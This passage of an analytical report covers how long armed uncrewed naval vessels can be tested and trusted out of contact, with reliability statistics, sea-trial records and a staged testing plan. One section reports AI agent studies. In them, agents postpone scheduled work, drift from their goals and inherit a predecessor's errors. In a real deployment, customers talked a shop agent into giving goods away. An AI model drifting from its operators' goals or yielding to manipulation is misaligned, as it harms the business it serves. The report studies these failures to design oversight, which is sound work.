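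Faults also accumulate when there is no crew to repair them. If two independent faults each occur about once in 50 days, the chance that both occur during a one-hour voyage is about 1 in 1.4 million. During a five-day voyage it is about 1 in 110, so a voyage 120 times as long is about 13,000 times as likely to have both. Testers who repair the vessel and restart the test every morning will miss most of these cases.

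A longer voyage also exposes learned components to conditions that their training data may have lacked, such as low sun on wet lenses or a fishing fleet with unfamiliar lights. A two-hour test on a clear day will probably include none of them. The software may still report high confidence in such conditions, so the monitor needs other evidence of trouble, such as disagreement between radar and camera.

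### AI agents left alone for weeks

Researchers have recently begun to test AI agents, language models that choose and carry out actions with software tools, over long unsupervised runs. One of the first tests was Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which agents managed a simulated vending-machine business. Each task was simple, but a run used more than 20 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and results varied a lot between runs. Its successor lasts a simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers and averages each model's results over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

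*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed weeks of real news, market data and social media to eight models on eight tasks, with three to six runs per setup. In one run, an agent that had to deliver a daily digest worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and tried to deliver all the remaining digests on the last day. Differences between repeated runs of the same setup were the largest source of variation on every task. Poor early choices also tended to last. On one task, an agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while the same model waking every six hours scored 38.

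On the two tasks that involved operating websites, agents did better when scheduled jobs woke them than when they chose how long to sleep. On a forecasting task, the schedule made them worse, because they kept revising their forecasts towards certainty. This suggests fairly clearly that a separate clock should start a vessel's 72-hour check, and that the software being checked shouldn't be able to postpone it.

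An experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) resembles the 72-hour rule more closely. Agents managing a simulated share portfolio had to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 steps, detect on their own that they had passed a threshold, and then switch to maximising profit. The newer models consistently detected the threshold, but some then followed the new goal poorly.

The results were worse when newer models took over from an older one that had already gone wrong. Most identified the right goal and bought the right shares with new money, but they didn't sell the wrong shares they already held. In the 32-step version, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. A vessel making a similar mistake would turn for the meeting point on time but leave its launcher armed. A backup computer that takes over from a faulty one and reads its log to catch up could inherit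 mistakes in a similar way.

Errors can also build up step by step. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability *r*^*H*, so a system that is 99 percent reliable at each step has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models. On a search task, seven of them always succeeded when the task took two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it took sixteen.

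These figures are weak evidence about current systems, because the models tested were old or small and the best models now handle much longer tasks. Mittal's projections are also hard to follow. An average reliability of 0.61 should give about 2 percent success over eight steps, but the paper projects 42 percent.

Groups of agents can diverge even more. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The towns had the same rules but used different models. In the town run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, no crimes were recorded and all ten agents survived. In the Grok 4.1 Fast town, all ten were dead within four days. Three agents survived in a town with a mixture of models, where some agents behaved differently than they did among agents running the same model. The company that makes the platform ran the study and published figures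 for one representative run per town, though it reports that repeat runs followed the same broad pattern. The mixed town is the most interesting for a navy that buys vessels from three companies, because it suggests testing the vessels together as well as one at a time.

Real deployments have gone wrong too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 56 of 695 cases as behaviour that drifts over time. In one, customers at an office shop persuaded a Claude agent, over three weeks, to cut its prices to zero and buy a live fish. The paper also describes permissions that remain in force after the conditions behind them have changed, a problem expiry times are meant to solve. Anthropic, which ran its own shops with Claude, reports much better results in a second phase but says the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" is still wide.

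Most published control software for vessels consists of state machines, route planners and collision-avoidance programs rather than language models. A state machine can't be persuaded to give away its cargo. It normally does the same thing given the same inputs, so differences between its voyages come mainly from conditions at sea. The failure rates above therefore don't apply to this software, but it can be tested the same way, by running the test for the full duration, repeating it, and looking at the worst run as well as the average.

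Jin and colleagues' results are more relevant to a vessel that uses a language model to interpret images or revise its plans. They left out the most powerful models because of their cost, so the results probably understate how well the best agents perform. But a vessel without a link can use only a model that runs aboard, which may well be a smaller one. The vessel's weapons rule should be in the monitor, where the model can't change it.

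### Realistic tests, and when to repeat them

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires realistic testing of armed systems against enemies who adapt. It lists jamming, false signals, software errors and unanticipated situations among the causes of failure. Given that list, a test that only cuts the communications link in calm water would be hard to defend as realistic. Tests that combine faults and use adversarial search would fit much better, although the directive doesn't name those methods or set a minimum test length.

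After initial operational testing, the department must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible to check that an update hasn't weakened critical safety features, and to identify new operating states. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order additional tests for each new or revised state. A change to the "state transition matrix", which shows how the system can move from one state to another, may require testing the whole system again.

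The five-state model of lost contact described earlier allows eight of the 20 possible moves between states. Adding a sixth state, such as heading out to sea in a gale, would clearly count as a change to the matrix. It would create ten more possible moves, and the testers would have to check that the vessel makes only the intended ones.

It is less clear whether changing the timer from 72 to 120 hours calls for new tests. The vessel would stay armed for two more days, with more position error, dirtier sensors and a greater chance of combined faults. But the states and the moves between them stay the same, so an engineer could treat the change as a new setting. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which is broad enough to include the time since the last message. On that reading, hours 73 to 120 are new armed states and can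 trigger new tests.

The navy should adopt that reading and write the longest tested silence into the specification. If someone later wants a longer one, the computers can rerun the simulated voyages overnight, but the adversarial search will need new training, and a full-length run on the vessel's own computers will take at least five days.

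## Sea trials and what they can prove

How long a navy can sensibly let its vessels operate without contact depends on what they have already done at sea. Uncrewed ships have made ocean voyages since 2020, but usually with people monitoring them over a working link and often with a crew aboard. As of late 2026, no navy appears to have published a trial in which it deliberately cut a large vessel's link for days.

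### Ocean voyages with a working link

The Pentagon's Ghost Fleet Overlord programme built prototypes for the Navy's large uncrewed ships. *DOD's Autonomous Vessel Sails Through Transit Test, Participates in Exercise Dawn Blitz* (Lopez, 2021) reports that one prototype travelled more than 4,700 nautical miles, almost entirely autonomously. *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (U.S. Navy, 2021) reports that a second ship, Nomad, then sailed 4,421 miles from the Gulf Coast to the West Coast, 98 percent of it autonomously. Both ships went through the Panama Canal in manual mode. The 98 percent is a share of distance, and the share of time would be lower because a mile of canal takes much longer than a mile of ocean.

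Defiant is a 180-foot prototype with no room for a crew. It comes from the No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2025 it made its first ocean passage, more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington State to southern California in five days, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*. It sailed another 1,000 miles later that month. DARPA wants the design to last up to a year at sea without human intervention, so five days is about 1 percent of the goal. According to the trade site Naval Technology, Defiant is designed to operate in Sea State 5 and survive the higher waves of Sea State 7, but DARPA's log doesn't record the sea states the ship has met.

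The best recent evidence of how an uncrewed vessel handles a week alone at sea comes from a much smaller boat, the 38-foot T38 Devil Ray. Its manufacturer, MARTAC (2026), reports that one belonging to a Navy test range spent 192 hours off California without an escort. It averaged just over 4 knots, or about 800 nautical miles in total, and ran on one engine at a time for two days to extend its endurance. Conditions averaged Sea State 3, with waves of 1.5 to 4 feet, and reached Sea State 5, with waves of up to 10 feet. At its farthest the boat was 400 miles out, a 20-hour trip for a rescue ship at 20 knots, so the range clearly trusted it. But MARTAC doesn't mention cutting the boat's link to its operators. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) lists line-of-sight radio, mobile-phone networks and Starlink among the links the boat can use.

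*Success at Sea* (Hagen, 2025) describes the longest and most closely watched of these voyages. The Lightfish, a small solar-powered boat, left South Carolina on 30 June 2025 and reached Portugal 71 days later. Engineers monitored it around the clock, and at least twice a day one Navy command handed control to another. A Navy lieutenant who met the boat in Portugal said that "people tend to underestimate just how manned unmanned operations are". The voyage's roughly 140 handovers are good evidence that navies can transfer control over a working link, but almost no evidence of how a vessel behaves when it loses contact.

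Underwater trials come closer to losing contact for real, because a submerged craft can't use ordinary radio. In October 2026 MARS, an uncrewed boat from the British company SubSea Craft, launched several Arowana underwater vehicles off California, which made simulated attacks on targets beyond the horizon, according to MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026). But the whole exercise lasted only four days, and a single attack run takes far less time. I-Connect007's *Manta Ray UUV Prototype Completes In-Water Testing* describes DARPA's tests of Manta Ray, a large underwater glider meant for long missions. Research submarines that work under ice probably still have the most experience of being out of contact, though two of them, Autosub2 and Ran, never returned.

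Some tests may have included a broken link without much publicity. Two small vessels that HII built for the US Marine Corps went through "degraded-environment testing", according to MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026). The phrase could cover jamming, bad weather or both.

### What the crews had to fix

The most detailed public count of human interventions comes from a Pacific voyage that ended in January 2024. Four prototypes, Ranger, Mariner, Seahawk and Sea Hunter, covered a combined 46,651 nautical miles with crews aboard to monitor them. *Stormy seas* (Valenti, 2024) reports that the crews intervened 157 times, or once every 28 hours, which implies about 4,400 vessel-hours at sea and an average speed of 10.6 knots. The Navy also said that the ships' masters had disabled the vessels 13 times, "once every eight days", but that rate would imply only 2,500 vessel-hours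 and an average speed of nearly 19 knots, which is much harder to believe.

Captain Scot Searles, who ran the programme, said that more than two-thirds of the interventions had nothing to do with autonomy. Crews had reloaded encryption keys, resynchronised encryption equipment, or stepped in for their own convenience. The encryption faults are among the most important for a vessel that must operate without contact, because it can't read its orders if it can't decrypt them. With nobody aboard to reload the keys, such a fault could cut off communication until the vessel returns home.

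The other 48 interventions included 11 for hull, mechanical or electrical trouble and 17 for sensing and perception. Searles said that the perception problems depended heavily on the weather, and blamed only nine interventions on the software's manoeuvring decisions. Valenti objects that chasing false contacts in bad weather is an autonomy problem too, and that the software still has trouble telling whitecaps from real obstacles. That objection is right, because a ship in mid-ocean has to operate in whatever weather it meets.

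At the same rates, a vessel alone for 30 days would have about 1.8 mechanical problems, 2.8 perception problems and 1.5 bad manoeuvring decisions. Newer software should do better. Searles also thought human captains can be over-cautious, and said that fewer than half of the 13 disablings reflected actual concerns. But some of those crews were surely right to step in, and nobody can step in on an uncrewed vessel that has lost contact.

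### Two accidents off California

Small boats have had more dramatic failures. During a Navy test in July 2025, one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The struck boat was adrift and the other was moving fast, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

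Weeks earlier, a support boat had been towing another drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water, and he was rescued. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

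A vessel that pauses by default when it loses contact may end up adrift like the boat that stalled, and other uncrewed vessels nearby may not avoid it. Recovery crews also face a risk, as the towing accident shows, because a crew that takes a vessel in tow after six days of silence can't be sure what its software will do next. The vessel therefore needs a switch on the outside of the hull that physically disconnects the engine.

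### How reliable the machinery has to be

Suppose critical breakdowns, the kind that end a mission, happen at a constant rate, with an average of *M* hours between them. The chance of getting through *t* hours without one is e^(−t/M). For a 90 percent chance over a 30-day mission of 720 hours, the vessel needs

**M = 720 / (−ln 0.9) ≈ 6,800 hours**

which is more than nine months of continuous running.

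The 11 mechanical interventions on the Pacific voyage came about 400 hours apart. If all 11 were for problems that would have ended an uncrewed ship's mission, such a ship would have about a one in six chance of completing 30 days. If only one was, the chance would be 85 percent. The published figures don't show which estimate is closer.

One successful voyage is weak evidence of reliability, because an unreliable boat can finish one by luck. If a boat runs for *t* hours without a critical breakdown, we can be 95 percent confident only that *M*, its mean time between critical breakdowns, is at least *t*/ln 20, or about a third of *t*. If the T38 had no critical breakdown on its 192-hour trip, its *M* is probably at least 64 hours. A boat that broke down every 64 hours on average would still finish a trip of that length once in 20 attempts. To show that *M* is at least 6,800 hours, a navy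 needs about 20,500 hours without a critical breakdown, or 29 missions of 30 days.

Some of those hours can come from tests on land. O'Rourke reports that the Navy made land-based testing of propulsion equipment a central part of its plans after congressional committees worried that it was leaving too little time to develop key technologies. An engine on a test stand can run for a month while mechanics watch it, but it isn't exposed to the rolling and salty air it would face at sea.

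The constant rate is also doubtful, because parts wear and marine growth builds up on the hull. The Lightfish arrived in Portugal with dozens of barnacles on its underside. Thirty trips of one day, with a service after each, are therefore much easier than one trip of 30 days, even though the total hours are the same.

### Why it takes 299 missions

A breakdown may cost the navy a ship, but a dangerous act can kill people or start a war. Examples are firing without permission, entering forbidden waters, and hitting a ship that the vessel should have avoided. If each silent mission has a probability *p* of ending in a dangerous act, the chance that *n* missions in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 1 in 100, the navy needs 0.99^n to be no more than 0.05:

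**n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so 299 missions**

At 30 days each, that is about 215,000 hours, or nearly 25 years for one vessel. The 30 vessels that the US Navy ordered in September could accumulate those hours in about 10 months if they all stayed at sea without a break. Leidos reports 14,000 hours of autonomous operation in more than a decade, according to Seapower's *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026). That is enough for only 19 missions, even if the vessels had been out of contact with their operators for every hour.

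A single dangerous act raises the number of missions needed from 299 to 473. Even a vessel with a true rate of one dangerous act per 1,000 missions, ten times better than required, has a 26 percent chance of at least one in 299 missions.

One dangerous act per 100 missions is not a very demanding standard. If 30 vessels each made six silent missions a year at that rate, the fleet would average almost two dangerous acts a year. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the fleet would need to complete 2,995 missions without a dangerous act, which would take more than 16 years.

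The calculation also treats the missions as independent, but they aren't. If thirty vessels run the same software in the same ocean during one summer, none of them will reveal a fault that appears only in winter. A month in empty water gives a vessel few chances to do anything dangerous, so the navy should also count how many ships each vessel met and how long it went without satellite navigation.

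Changes to the ship are a further problem. DARPA altered Defiant over the winter of 2025–26 to make it more reliable, and by March it was testing new software for perception, navigation and machinery control. Naval Technology reports that Hyliion won a contract in May to test a new kind of generator aboard. In November, Arc announced that it would supply a new electrical system, according to Seapower's *Arc to Power DARPA's No Manning Required Ship Program* (2026). Engineers should keep changing a prototype, but a ship that changes every few months never completes a ten-month count.

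Not every change has to restart every count. A new generator restarts the count of breakdowns, but it may also affect the count of dangerous acts. Arc's system, for example, should be able to resolve faults by itself, and if a system like that briefly cut the power to do so, the cut could reset the link-loss timer. Engineers have to trace what a change can affect before they decide which results are still valid.

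### Ways to need fewer missions

One way to reduce the number of missions needed is to count what the navy already knows. In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes what experts believe before the trials. If the prior chance that *p* is higher than any value *x* is (1 − x)^b, then *b* works like a count of clean missions completed, and the navy needs only 298.1 − *b* more. If experts are 50 percent confident that *p* is below 1 in 100, *b* is 69, which leaves 230 missions. If they are 90 percent confident, *b* is 229, which leaves 69.

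Raising the experts' confidence from 50 to 90 percent cuts 161 missions from the trials without any testing at sea, and those experts may well have designed or bought the vessel. An independent team should therefore set the prior and give little credit for hours with a working link. If an hour with a link counts for a tenth of an hour without one, Leidos's 19 missions' worth of hours shrinks to about two.

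Simulation can add thousands of voyages overnight, and real trials can check whether the simulator correctly predicts fuel use, position errors and close passes. The simulator may still be wrong about rare events. A fault that occurs once in 100 missions has a 74 percent chance of not appearing in 30 real missions, so a simulator that omits the fault could still match all 30. A simulator that didn't model whitecaps would have missed some of the trouble that crews reported in bad weather.

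Testers can also arrange difficult encounters at sea instead of waiting for them. *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Saronic's 180-foot Marauder went through more than 140 scenarios before the company won the contract. Testers learn far more per day this way, but because they chose the scenarios, they can't convert the results into a rate per mission without knowing how often each situation arises in real life.

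Counting near misses saves the most time. Suppose one near miss in 20 turns into a dangerous act. Fourteen missions without any are enough to show that fewer than 1 mission in 5 has a near miss, which puts the rate of dangerous acts below 1 in 100 missions. But the ratio is a guess, and if it is actually one in four, the same 14 missions show only that the rate is below 1 in 20. Passing too close to a trawler is also weak evidence of whether the vessel will fire without permission. And a silent vessel can't record a near miss with a boat its sensors never detected, so some trials need an independent observer.

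All of these methods are worth using, but they are better at finding faults than at proving that few remain. A navy that relies on them should disclose, at least to the officials who approve the vessel, how many of the missions it counts took place at sea and out of contact with operators.

### Letting the silence grow

A navy can start with an hour of silence rather than 30 days, while people are close enough to help, and allow longer silences as evidence builds up. The steps below are invented, but each of the first three passes another threshold in the earlier specification (10 minutes, 12 hours and 5 days), so it tests a rule that the previous step was too short to test.

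| Longest silence | Safeguard | Clean periods needed | Shortest time with 30 vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Escort in sight | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1 day | Escort an hour away | 59 | 2 days |
| 7 days | Recovery ship a day away | 299 | 70 days |
| 30 days | Tracker and remote stop only | 299 | 300 days |

Fifty-nine periods without a dangerous act show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 20 ends in one. That is good enough when an escort can step in, but the later steps need the stricter standard. The whole programme takes just over a year if nothing goes wrong and no vessel stops for fuel. With three vessels it would take about ten years. A small navy would therefore have to use the shortcuts or accept a weaker standard, such as a rate below 1 in 10, which takes 29 periods without a dangerous act to show.

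At every step the vessel should carry a tracker and a remote stop command on a separate radio that its main software can't use. The software then really does lose contact, but people ashore can still find the vessel and stop its engine. The launcher should be a dummy that records any command to fire. Testers should cut the link in different ways, because a vessel may respond correctly when the station stops transmitting but badly when somebody jams the signal or unplugs the vessel's antenna.

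Vessels should need more than a count of trials without failures to move on to a longer period without contact. Before each increase, engineers should be able to explain everything in the logs, and the vessels should have changed stage on time, waited for an operator's order after contact returned, and operated in the worst sea that the next step allows. A vessel whose trials never went beyond Sea State 5 shouldn't start a month without contact in the North Pacific in winter, since nobody can recall it when the forecast changes.

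The navy also needs to decide in advance what sends vessels back:

- **A dangerous act** returns every vessel with the same software to one hour, because the others have the same fault.
- **A change to the software** that handles lost contact, navigation or weapons does the same, though the navy may repeat the early steps quickly and give some credit for earlier results.
- **A gap in the log** means that the period doesn't count, and a second gap on the same vessel sends it back one step.
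- **Too many near misses** send the fleet back one step.

The limit for near misses is hard to set. Suppose 30 missions normally produce three near misses, and seven or more send the fleet back. At the normal rate, the fleet will still reach seven by chance about 3 percent of the time. But if the true rate doubles, the next 30 missions have only a 39 percent chance of reaching seven. Engineers should therefore investigate every near miss instead of waiting for the total to reach the limit.

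The strongest objection to a programme like this is that a war may start before the year of trials is over. A commander may then reasonably send a vessel out of contact for longer than anyone has tested, especially if it is unarmed. The commander should sign to accept the risk of the untested period, much as Autosub3's owner accepted the risk of losing the submarine before it went under the ice.

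In peacetime the early steps cost very little. The Navy's original requirement for its medium vessels was a range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in Sea State 4, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare*. That run lasts 100 hours, long enough for several one-hour cuts in contact and a one-day cut, but it ends before five days have passed. On 23 September 2026 the Navy invited companies to a second phase of testing, Naval Today reports. The Navy could add a seven-day cut to that phase before the first production vessels arrive.
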